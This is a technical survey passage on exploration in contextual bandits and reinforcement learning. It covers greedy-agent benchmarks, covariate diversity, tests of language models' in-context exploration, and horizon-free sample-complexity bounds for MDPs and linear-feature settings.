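### Greedy agents in the Bake-off

Bietti and colleagues compared exploration methods on 516 datasets with one correct label per example, five with several correct labels, and three with graded costs. All the methods used linear models. Besides greedy and ε-greedy agents, the main contenders were three more elaborate methods:

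- RegCB is a confidence-bound method. For each action, it estimates the lowest loss that any model could predict while still fitting the past data almost as well as the best model does. It then takes the action with the lowest such loss.
- Bag approximates Thompson sampling with several policies. Each policy trains on each new example a random number of times, once on average, so the policies come to differ. Bootstrapped DQN uses a similar idea.
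- Cover-NU also keeps several policies, but rewards the later ones for choosing actions that the earlier ones neglect. It explores only among actions that at least one policy recommends.

To compare two methods, Bietti and colleagues counted the datasets on which the first did significantly better and subtracted the number on which it did significantly worse. They chose each method's settings on some of the datasets and tested them on the other 322, where they adjusted only the learning rate. In a second comparison, on 521 datasets, every method used its best settings for each dataset. A positive number in the table means that the first method named did significantly better on more datasets than it did significantly worse.

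| Losses for right and wrong answers | Settings | RegCB against greedy | Cover-NU against greedy | Greedy against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | Fixed, 322 datasets | +9 | −11 | +53 |
| 0 and 1 | Fixed, 322 datasets | +62 | +17 | +51 |
| −1 and 0 | Best for each dataset, 521 datasets | +32 | +88 | +59 |
| 0 and 1 | Best for each dataset, 521 datasets | +121 | +145 | +6 |

In the first row, the greedy agent comes second to RegCB, which has a net lead of only 9. That is weak evidence that RegCB is better, because the significance test had a 5% threshold, and two equally good methods with independent errors would each win about 16 of the 322 datasets by luck. Greedy's lead of 53 over ε-greedy is much harder to explain by luck.

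Tuning for each dataset changes the order and puts Cover-NU well ahead of greedy. This is partly because Cover-NU had 18 combinations of settings to choose from, the most of any method, while others had as few as 1. The best of many runs tends to look better than the best of a few. The rows with fixed settings are closer to practice, because someone running a live website can't replay the same visitors under every setting and keep the best run.

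Results also depend heavily on how the losses are coded. If a model's predictions start at zero, coding a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1 makes the model optimistic, so even a greedy agent tries actions it knows little about. Coding them as −1 and 0 removes this optimism, because a prediction of 0 then means that the answer is wrong. The greedy agent nevertheless did significantly better with −1 and 0 on 132 datasets and worse on only 42. Any extra exploration that the optimism caused apparently did more harm than good on most of these datasets.

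Bietti and colleagues suggest a different reason for the effect of the coding. An agent is usually wrong at first, so starting from a guess of "wrong" makes learning less noisy. Once the agent is usually right, learning should be less noisy with losses of 0 and 1. This fits the results on datasets with more than 10,000 examples, where RegCB and Cover-NU did better with that coding.

The datasets also favour greedy agents. Only 83 of the 322 held-out datasets have three or more actions. Nearly all the rest have two labels, one of them right, so the reward for either action reveals what the other would have earned. The algorithms don't make this inference, because they fit each action's losses separately, but these tasks still contain little hidden information to explore for. Greedy's success does not come only from the two-label tasks, however. On the 83 datasets with more actions, it still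 beat ε-greedy on a net 18 datasets, though it lost to RegCB on a net 7 and to Cover-NU on a net 4.

Greedy did especially well on datasets where supervised learning makes few mistakes, but did far worse than Cover-NU on some others. An average over many datasets can hide these failures, and someone who runs an agent on a single website needs to know whether Greedy would fail there.

Some exploration is also useful in ways that regret doesn't measure. A greedy agent's records don't include what other actions would have earned in the same contexts, so an engineer can't use them to evaluate a very different policy. When Bietti and colleagues used each agent's records to estimate the performance of a random policy, the estimates from ε-greedy's records were among the most accurate.

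### How varied contexts can replace exploration

A greedy agent can gather varied data by accident, because it may take different actions in different contexts. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this accidental variety is enough without deliberate exploration. In their setting, the context is a list of numbers X, and action i gives a reward of X · βᵢ plus noise, where βᵢ is an unknown list of weights. The agent fits the weights by ordinary linear regression after each round and always takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

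For example, suppose the context X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that action 1 earns 0.5X on average and action 2 earns 0.2X. The best policy takes action 1 when X = +1 and action 2 when X = −1, because action 2 then loses less. If the agent's estimates put the two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, in the wrong order, it makes the opposite choice in both contexts. But it still takes each action in about half of all rounds, so it keeps learning about both and eventually corrects the mistake.

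Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. It requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every list of numbers u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[ X Xᵀ 1{X · u ≥ 0} ] ≥ λ₀.

Here u is the difference between the agent's estimated weights for the two actions, so X · u ≥ 0 holds in the contexts where the agent prefers the first. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much those contexts vary along the direction where they vary least. If the condition holds, the contexts in which the agent takes an action vary enough for the agent to learn all of that action's weights, however wrong its estimates are.

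The agent therefore takes each action with probability at least λ₀ / x², where x is the largest possible length of X. In the small case, λ₀ is 1/2 and x is 1, so this bound is 1/2, which matches the half of all rounds found above. With two actions, and under some standard assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy agent's regret grows only in proportion to ln T. No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly in this setting.

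Kannan and colleagues (2018) studied a case in which an adversary picks the contexts but random noise then disturbs them. According to Bastani and colleagues' summary, a greedy agent's regret can still grow at the slowest possible rate, even if the noise is small.

The condition is easy to break. Linear models often include a constant feature that equals 1 in every context, so that an action can be better or worse in all of them. If u is −1 for that feature and 0 for all the others, X · u is −1 in every context, and the condition fails. The agent may then estimate that one action is worse in every context and stop trying it. The theorem may therefore not apply to many of the Bake-off's datasets. Bietti and colleagues mention varied contexts, random tie-breaking, and noise from updating the model after every example as possible reasons for the greedy agent's success there.

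Without covariate diversity, or with more than two actions, the greedy agent may still find the best policy, but it may also fail and accumulate regret at a steady rate. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm for this situation, Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and checks whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to a standard method that explores. The check needs only the contexts and rewards the agent has already observed.

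### A bandit in which a greedy agent gets stuck

Varied contexts help only if the agent uses what it learns in one context to predict rewards in another. Take contexts A and B again, but let each reward be either 1 or 0, with the earlier rewards as the probabilities of a 1. In A, the probability is 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2. In B, it is 0.2 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2. The agent keeps a separate average for each action in each context. It tries each action once in each context, then always chooses the one with the higher average there.

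In context A, action 1 fails on its first try with probability 0.3, and action 2 succeeds on its first try with probability 0.4. Both happen with probability 0.12, which leaves action 1 with an average of 0. Action 2's average stays above 0 because it has at least one success. The agent therefore takes action 2 in A forever, and nothing it learns in B can correct this.

The same thing happens in B with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A stuck agent loses 0.3 per round in A and 0.7 per round in B, and each context comes up half the time. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.12 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.025 per round, or 25 over 1,000 rounds. This is twice the long-run loss of ε-greedy with ε = 0.05. The true figure is higher because the agent can also get stuck after a longer run of bad luck.

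Small changes to the same task remove the problem or make it worse. With fixed payoffs, the greedy agent makes no more mistakes after trying everything once. If it doesn't try everything first and its estimates start at 0, it keeps whichever action it takes first, because any positive reward beats 0. It then chooses wrongly in each context with probability 1/2. If its estimates start at 1 instead, the first action's estimate drops after it is tried, so the agent tries the other and then settles on the better one. Anyone who uses a bandit to test exploration should therefore report the noise, the initial estimates and any forced first tries, as well as the payoffs.

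The number of rounds also matters, because exploration lowers reward at first and raises it later. In a short test, an agent that explores properly may do worse than one that doesn't.

### Agents that learn from their input

Some agents, like Rabinowitz's meta-learner, learn a new task without changing their weights, using a record of past actions and rewards in their input or memory. A bandit tests whether such an agent's weights encode a good way to explore.

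Early agents of this kind learned the method by training on many related tasks. In 2016, Duan and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang and colleagues (*Learning to Reinforcement Learn*) trained recurrent networks this way. In 2023, Lee and colleagues introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns from many solved tasks to predict the best action from a record of interactions. They showed that this model can carry out classical methods such as Thompson sampling.

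A general-purpose language model has had no such training. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one could explore anyway, using bandits without contexts. In the main task, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. In each round, the prompt described the task and the previous rounds.

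The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs:

- the story (pressing buttons or showing advertisements);
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore;
- whether the history was a raw list or a summary with each action's average reward;
- whether the model answered with one action or with probabilities for all of them;
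- whether it could reason in writing before it answered.

Most combinations failed in one of two ways. In a suffix failure, the model stops choosing the best action and never returns to it. In 50% of runs, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt never chose the best button in the second half of the game, compared with 48% for a greedy agent and 2% for UCB. In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps choosing all the actions about equally often and never uses what it has learned. This happened to GPT-4 in two set-ups where it answered with probabilities.

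The only combination that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summarized history and a strong reminder to reason first. In a longer test of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when the same prompt gave the raw history. Since a program computed the averages in the summary, the better result doesn't show that GPT-4 could explore unaided.

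Judging these agents by reward alone would have been misleading. On a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse button and 1 means always choosing the best, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median score of 0.63 after 100 rounds. The successful combination scored 0.47, the same as Thompson sampling. In about half of its runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 had settled on the best button early, by luck, and lost no reward to exploring the others. Over 500 rounds, it fell clearly behind the standard methods. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, runs in which the agent never chooses the best button in the second half, because these show up in short runs. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still used this measure two years later, and it describes the plain bandit as a minimal "unit test" for new exploration strategies.

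### Adding contexts and adding help

Nie and colleagues extended these tests to contextual bandits. Their benchmark, BanditBench, has 16 plain bandit tasks and two contextual ones. In the contextual tasks, the model recommends a film to each of a series of users, choosing from 10 films in one task and 30 in the other. The context gives the user's age, occupation and location, plus five numbers that summarize the user's tastes. The study tested older models from Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.5 families.

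The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons with other agents in which an agent earned significantly more. There were only two contextual tasks, so their win rates are based on few comparisons.

| Agent | Plain bandits | Contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, raw history | 45.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with UCB's numbers | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw history | 27.7% | 0% |
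| Gemini 1.5 Flash, with UCB's numbers | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| UCB or LinUCB itself | 90.6% | 96.4% |

In the rows "with UCB's numbers", a program gave the model each action's estimated reward and uncertainty bonus. In principle, the model only had to add the two and pick the action with the largest sum. This helped most in the contextual tasks, where no simple table of averages sums up the history. But with this help, an agent doesn't have to work out how uncertain it is, so its results are weak evidence about its own ability to explore. The model also didn't use the numbers reliably, or it would have matched LinUCB.

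Training the model to imitate UCB worked better. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model, Flash, on records of UCB's choices. Its win rate in the contextual tasks rose to 89.3% when it also received UCB's numbers, but reached only 28.6% with raw histories in both training and testing. In plain bandits, training on easy tasks with five actions also raised its win rate on hard tasks with 20 actions from 34.0% to 48.4%.

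### Why language models act greedily

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used plain bandits to look for the causes of such failures in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They then tested a remedy on both plain and contextual bandits.

The most common problem was greediness. With ten actions and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried only 40% of the actions on average and the larger two 65%, even when they could reason in writing. The models stopped trying new actions after about ten rounds. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its input, even if its reward was low. When the history contained many repetitions, it took the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on text, where copying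 a pattern often gives the right continuation.

In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate its values and act on them. The model identified the right action in 87% of cases. Even when it did, it usually took the best of the actions it had already tried. The paper gives the share of these greedy choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another. The model's reasoning thus poorly predicts its actions, and testing only whether it could explain UCB would have overestimated its ability to explore.

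When the agent tried every action once before the model took over, the largest model performed nearly as well as UCB. This is good evidence that the model could use information well in these tasks and that its main weakness was gathering it.

Reinforcement learning reduced the problem but did not remove it. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on the rewards from many different bandits. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the actions, and its regret fell. It also improved in contextual bandits. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each action it had not yet tried raised the share of actions it tried from 50% to 70%. Imitating UCB again worked best, with regret close to that of UCB.

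The length of the test limits some of these comparisons. With 20 actions and 50 rounds, the larger models had lower regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run, since UCB spends the first 20 rounds trying each action once and has few rounds left to use what it learned. They consider 50 rounds enough for five or ten actions but not for 20.

### Exploring and exploiting tested separately

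An ordinary bandit score combines two abilities, gathering useful information and choosing well with the information at hand. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested them separately. A 2026 revision adds models from the GPT-5 family.

To test exploitation, researchers gave models a finished history and asked for the best action. In plain bandits with five actions, the models had to find the action with the highest average reward in a raw list. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often made mistakes, especially with long histories. Part of the failure that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found may therefore have come from poor arithmetic. Schmied and colleagues reached the opposite diagnosis for Gemma 2. Experimenters can't tell from a low bandit score which weakness caused it, so they need a control such as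 a summarized history or a forced first try of every action.

The contextual puzzles were harder. In the basic version, the context was a list of numbers, and each action's reward was a linear function of it plus noise. The history included every action's reward in every round, so the model didn't need to explore. In a puzzle with two actions and two-number contexts, the GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat ordinary linear regression. GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2 when it could run Python code.

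Linear regression has an advantage when rewards are linear in the context, so Harris and Slivkins also described everyday scenes in words, with rewards that were not linear. The regression was right only about 70% of the time, but it still beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Adding contexts to a bandit makes prediction much harder for a language model, so a model may score poorly on a contextual bandit for reasons unrelated to exploration.

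The exploration test measured whether a model could narrow down a very large set of actions. In one task, the actions were 1,682 films, and the model proposed 10 of them without seeing any rewards. The standard algorithm UCB1 then chose among these 10 for 1,000 rounds, with rewards based on one user's ratings. Averaged over 943 users, the total reward was 672 with proposals from Qwen-2.5, 735 with proposals from Mistral-7B and 570 with 10 random films. In another task, the actions were all possible titles for a research paper, and the reward depended on how close a title was in meaning to the real one. GPT-4o's suggestions also did much better than the alternatives.

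The model used what it already knew about films to leave out poor candidates, and UCB1 tried the remaining ones and learned from the results. Leaving out poor candidates is useful, but it isn't exploration in the sense of choosing actions to gain information. A language model may do it well and still act greedily when it has to explore. All these exploration tasks were plain bandits, without context.

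### The names of the actions

Most of the models in these studies are old, so their results don't describe what current models can do. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested newer ones: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. It used plain bandits with three actions, whose average rewards are 75, 50 and 25. In the main results the rewards have no noise, so trying each action once is enough to find the best. The prompt includes the average reward of each action tried, which removes most of the arithmetic.

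The actions' names differ between versions of the task. In one version, the names are random strings such as "f4tjo5". In another, they are "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and either match the rewards or have "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives the regret when the task is to choose between fields on a farm, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

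| Agent | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Gemini and Qwen matched UCB1, so some recent models can explore a simple bandit without special training. OLMo did this only when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem. When the same task was about farming or clothing, its regret was 0.47.

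With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 while hardly exploring, because they took the best action almost at once. Their scores alone could be mistaken for evidence of extremely good exploration. The misleading names expose the lack of exploration, because the same habit then leads the models to a poor action that they rarely abandon. Gemini was much less sensitive to names, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothing for a described customer and climate, and the names of the clothes misleadingly suggested which would suit.

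Lowering all the rewards by 100, to −25, −50 and −75, made the models explore more. A classical agent that uses only the differences between rewards would behave the same in both versions. Austin and colleagues think the models compare rewards with expectations learned from their training data, where a negative number usually means that something went wrong. A first reward below those expectations can then have much the same effect as optimistic initial estimates, since it makes the untried actions look better. Both Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch actions when the first reward was even slightly below zero.

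These figures come from only 10 runs per condition, and Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical conclusions would require more runs. The largest differences between helpful and misleading names are hard to explain by chance, but small differences between models mean little. Flash Lite is a small model, so the strongest models can probably do better.

A warning that names may be misleading made the models explore slightly more, and adding an instruction to explore had a much larger effect. Both usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. An experimenter who wants to measure exploration can avoid this problem by giving the actions random names. In a real application, though, the model's prior knowledge of the actions may be the main reason to use it, and a test that removes this knowledge may underestimate how well the model would do.

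## Are sequential problems harder to learn than one-step problems?

Agents that do well on bandits often fail on longer tasks. This may be because longer tasks need more data however good the agent is, or because the agents use their data badly. To tell these explanations apart, theorists work out how many episodes the best possible algorithm would need.

Researchers mostly study this question in small MDPs, where an agent can keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. Such an MDP has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the agent plays K episodes. Rewards are never negative, and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Without this cap, an agent that could earn 1 at every step would have H times as much to lose per episode as a bandit agent, which alone would make its regret larger.

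In a contextual bandit with S contexts, A actions and K rounds, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(SAK). This bound comes from treating the contexts as separate plain bandits. Each context comes up about K/S times, and the worst-case regret of a plain bandit over n rounds is about √(An). Summing over the S contexts gives S√(AK/S) = √(SAK). Equivalently, an agent needs about SA/ε² rounds to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

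### The horizon conjecture

Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that the best guarantees at the time hardly depended on the horizon, H, even though people regard long horizons as very challenging. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty. For example, many results assumed that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which rules out tasks with one large reward at the end. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that if only the total reward per episode is capped, regret must grow at least as fast as √(SAHK). An agent would then need about SAH/ε² episodes, so a task with 1,000 steps would take a thousand times as many episodes as a bandit.

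Ruosong Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of H. According to Li, Wang and Yang (2021) in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm lists policies so finely spaced that at least one must be nearly optimal, and it reuses each episode to evaluate many of them. The length of the list grows as a power of H, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of that length. However, going through the list takes exponential time.

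Zhang and colleagues then found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP). Apart from factors that are logarithmic in S, A, H and K, its regret is at most of order

√(SAK) + S²A.

The √(SAK) term is the same as in the bandit bound. The other term, S²A, is also the number of probabilities in the transition function, which a bandit agent doesn't have to learn. The two terms are equal when K = S³A. With 100 states and 10 actions, this happens at 10 million episodes, where each term is 100,000. After that, the √(SAK) term is larger, and MVP's guarantee is close to the best possible guarantee for a bandit.

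The guarantee is much weaker for shorter runs. Regret cannot exceed K, so in this example the S²A term makes the bound useless for the first 100,000 episodes. A bandit bound of √(SAK) becomes useful after about 1,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the S²A term is unavoidable in sequential problems or results from a weakness in their algorithm or proof.

### How optimism passes back through the episode

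MVP is an upper confidence bound method. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, n(s, a), and keeps an average reward r̂ and observed frequencies P̂ of the next states. When a count reaches a power of two, it finishes the episode and then recomputes its values from the last step back to the first:

Qₕ(s, a) = min{ r̂(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s, a), 1 }.

This is the Bellman equation with estimates in place of the true rewards and transitions, plus a bonus for uncertainty,

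bₕ(s, a) = c₁ √(v ι / n) + c₂ √(r̂ ι / n) + c₃ ι / n.

Here v is the variance of the next state's estimated value under P̂, and ι = ln(2/δ), where δ sets the risk of failure the guarantee allows. The constants are about 51, 2.8 and 60. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q.

The method works if every Q is, with high probability, at least as high as the true value of acting optimally. The agent then never dismisses a good action because of a few bad results. The proof goes backward through the episode. After the last step, all values are zero. Suppose the estimates Vₕ₊₁ are at least as high as the true values. If the agent used the true values in the formula for Qₕ, the bonus would cover any error in r̂ and P̂, so Qₕ would be high enough. It remains to show that replacing the true values with the estimates Vₕ₊₁ doesn't make Qₕ too low.

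This could fail because higher value estimates can shrink the bonus. Suppose an action leads equally often to two states with true values 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.25. If the agent overestimates the worse state's value as 1, the variance falls to 0 and the c₁ part of the bonus disappears, but the average value of the next state rises from 0.5 to 1. When n is large, the bonus is small, so the average rises by more than the bonus falls. When n is small, the c₃ part, which doesn't depend on the variance, makes up the difference. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants so that, for every n, if the estimates are optimistic at one step, they are also optimistic at the step before it.

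Earlier algorithms added extra terms to the bonus to allow for errors in Vₕ₊₁. To keep the final error below ε, they had to reduce the error at each step to about ε/H, so the number of episodes they needed grew at least linearly with H.

The cap on total reward explains why errors in MVP don't add up over a long episode. Its regret is roughly at most

√(sum of v over all steps) × √(sum of 1/n over all steps).

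For a fixed policy, the variances in one episode add up, on average, to no more than the variance of the total reward. Since that total lies between 0 and 1, K episodes contribute at most about K, however long they are. For each state-action pair, the sum of 1/n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like the logarithm of the number of visits. There are SA pairs, each visited at most KH times, so the total is at most about SA ln(KH). The square root of the product of these two bounds is about √(SAK ln(KH)), in which H appears only inside a logarithm.

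These constants suit a proof better than an experiment. With δ = 0.01, the c₃ part of the bonus alone exceeds 1, the highest possible value, until the agent has tried an action about 320 times in the same state.

### Removing the logarithm

Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that even a logarithmic dependence on H is unnecessary. Their algorithm needs (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes, which is exponential in the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, made the dependence on states polynomial, with regret of order √(S⁹A³K). They said it was still unclear whether reinforcement learning needs more samples than contextual bandits in the worst case.

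In July 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues proved the latest bound in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. It is of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, again with no H. The value of a state depends on how many steps remain, even when the transitions are the same at every step. Checking an agent's estimates against H different sets of values usually adds a factor of log H to the bound. But because rewards are never negative, a state's value cannot rise as fewer steps remain. If the values are rounded down to multiples of 0.01, each state's value can drop at most 100 times. With 100 states, there are then at most 10,001 different sets of rounded values, however long the episode is. The full proof needs more careful rounding, because simple rounding can create extra variance.

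The table compares these results for 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Result | Episodes needed | In the example | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for contextual bandits | SA/ε² | 10⁵ | None |
| Ruosong Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 10¹⁷ | Logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 10⁶ | Logarithmic |
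| Li and colleagues, 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | Over 10³⁰⁰ if the exponent is S | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 10²³ | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 10²⁰ | None |

For an episode of a million steps, the natural logarithm of H is only about 14, so MVP still has by far the best guarantee for a problem of this size. The later results matter mainly for the theoretical question, which remains open. Zhou and colleagues say that removing the S⁸A³ term would suggest that small MDPs are no harder than contextual bandits in the worst case. A proof that some extra term must grow faster than SA would instead show that MDPs are harder in shorter runs.

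### What the bounds count

The bounds are stated in episodes, and an episode of H steps gives the agent H observations, while a bandit agent gets one observation per round. If a task with 1,000 steps per episode needs as many episodes as a bandit task needs rounds, it takes 1,000 times as many actions. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of observations at least proportional to H, even if it can choose which state to start from. Whether the sequential task is harder therefore depends partly on whether difficulty is measured in episodes or steps.

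For tasks without episodes, where researchers count steps instead, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound that involves the diameter D, the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. For every algorithm, there is an MDP with S states and A actions in which the expected regret after T steps is at least T/4, for any T up to DSA/32. With D = 1,000, S = 100 and A = 10, this phase lasts about 31,000 steps. Long journeys between states can therefore cause regret that no algorithm can avoid in every MDP.

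The agent in these bounds also sees every state it visits. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies an agent that chooses a policy, runs it for an episode and learns only the total reward. With A actions and H steps per episode, its worst-case regret over T episodes is at least of order A^(H/2) √T, even with just two states at each step. For 10 actions and 20 steps, the bound stays above T, the maximum possible regret, until T reaches about 10²⁰, which is the number of different sequences of 20 actions.

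The problem is much easier if the agent sees the states, even if it still gets only one total reward at the end of each episode. Zhuo and colleagues describe earlier work that achieved regret polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and actions in this setting. Each episode gives the agent one equation, in which the total reward is the sum of the unknown rewards for the states and actions on its path, plus noise. With enough different paths, the agent can work out the separate rewards. Temporal credit assignment is therefore not exponentially hard in a small MDP whose states the agent can see. It may still be hard for a deep learning agent, since such an agent doesn't solve these equations directly.

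Another condition is that the transitions are the same at every step. If they can differ, an agent has to learn about each state separately for each of the H steps, because what it learns at step 3 doesn't apply at step 4. Replacing S by SH in the bandit formula gives √(SAHK), the rate that Jiang and Agarwal conjectured, which is correct in this setting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a lower bound for such MDPs and shows that MVP matches it up to logarithmic factors. A problem with 100 steps per episode then requires about 100 times as many episodes as a bandit with the same S and A.

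Capping the total reward also affects what a given accuracy means. Suppose a robot can earn up to 1 point at each of 100 steps. Dividing its rewards by 100 satisfies the cap, but an error of ε = 0.01 then equals 1 point per episode on the original scale. To get within 0.01 points on that scale, the robot would need ε = 0.0001, which would make the SA/ε² term 10,000 times as large.

Finally, the bounds are for the hardest MDP and the hardest bandit of a given size, so they don't imply that a particular bandit, such as the example with contexts A and B, stays equally easy when its actions start to affect later contexts. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Xu and colleagues that does show a gap between MDPs and contextual bandits, for bounds that take into account how much worse each action is than the best one.

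Worst-case bounds can also overstate how hard a particular task is. Zhuo and colleagues tested their algorithm on a problem in which offers arrive one at a time and the agent can accept only a few. The algorithm received only total rewards, yet it did about as well as a standard algorithm that received every state and reward.

### Why random exploration still fails

The failure of random moves in Deep Sea doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds, because the exponential cost comes from moving at random. A grid with N = 50 has 1,275 squares that the agent can reach and two actions, so S²A is only about 3.25 million, compared with about 10¹⁵ episodes for random moves. (Adding 0.01/N to every reward removes the penalties and keeps the total at or below 1, so the bounds apply.)

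An optimistic agent can do even better if it knows that its moves always have the same result. It assigns the maximum value to every move it hasn't tried, then plans the path that looks best. In each episode, it either tries something new or follows a path it knows completely. Because its estimates are never too low, a known path that still looks best must be optimal. There are 2,550 combinations of square and move, so the agent needs at most 2,550 episodes to try them all.

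Importance weighting needs exponentially many episodes for a related reason. It uses only whole episodes, whereas MVP learns about each transition separately and can combine transitions that never occurred in the same episode.

An agent that fails in Deep Sea thus fails because of how it explores, and a better algorithm can fix this without an exponential amount of data. But this depends on S being small. In a task with camera images, almost every image is a new state, so a bound that grows with S is useless. A bandit agent that kept a separate estimate for every image would have the same problem. Both kinds of agent need to apply what they learn in one state to others.

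### Learning from features

The simplest way to do this is to describe each pair of state and action by a list of d numbers, called features, φ(s, a). In a linear bandit, the average reward is φ(s, a) · θ, where θ is an unknown list of weights. The agent can estimate θ by regression, so the amount of data it needs depends on d, not on the number of contexts. This works even when there are very many actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for contextual bandits with this kind of linear structure and a continuous range of actions.

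The natural counterpart in an MDP is to assume that the value of acting optimally is linear, Q⋆(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ. With H = 1, this is the linear bandit. For longer horizons, the assumption is far too weak.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed this first for values that are only approximately linear. Its MDP is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step and only one final state gives a reward. Each state has a random list of features, φ, and different lists are nearly orthogonal. If θ is the feature list of a state on the path to the reward, φ · θ is close to 1 for that state and close to 0 for the others at the same level. The features can therefore represent the solution, but the agent still has to try the final states one by one to find it. With an allowed error of 0.1, about 55,000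 features are enough for a tree with 50 levels, which has more than 10¹⁴ final states.

The agent in this example knows all the transitions and lacks only the rewards, so it can easily reach any state it chooses. Du and colleagues conclude that the difficulty isn't exploration in the usual sense. Later work extended their result to bandits with approximately linear rewards and a huge number of actions, so it doesn't cleanly separate sequential problems from bandits. Another of their results separates the two more clearly. If the best policy is an exactly linear function of the features, a one-step task amounts to learning one linear classifier, which takes a polynomial number of samples, whereas a task with H steps can take exponentially many.

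Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) resolved an open question in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* by proving that sequential problems can be exponentially hard even when values are exactly linear. This holds even if the agent can use a simulator to try any action in any state. In their construction, the best action is better than the others by at least 0.25 at the first step, but this gap shrinks by a constant factor at every later step until random rewards at the last step hide it. If the gap halved each time, it would be only about 0.0000005 at step 20. The agent could also find the best action by trying it, but there are exponentially many actions. The paper also gives an algorithm for which about H⁵dᴴ⁺¹/ε² queries are enough, which is d²/ε² for one-step problems (H = 1).

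In a bandit, a large gap between the best action and the rest makes learning easier. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a large gap isn't enough to make learning easy in an MDP if the agent has to play each episode from the start. In the paper's construction, an agent that hasn't found the best action has at least a 50% chance at each step of falling into a state where it can learn nothing more. It can learn which action is best only by trying that action or by avoiding that state until the last step. With 30 steps, the chance of avoiding it that long is at most about 1 in 500 million. With a simulator, the agent could go straight to the last step, where the rewards are linear, and find the parameter θ by regression. A bandit agent can do this without a simulator because its first step is also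 its last.

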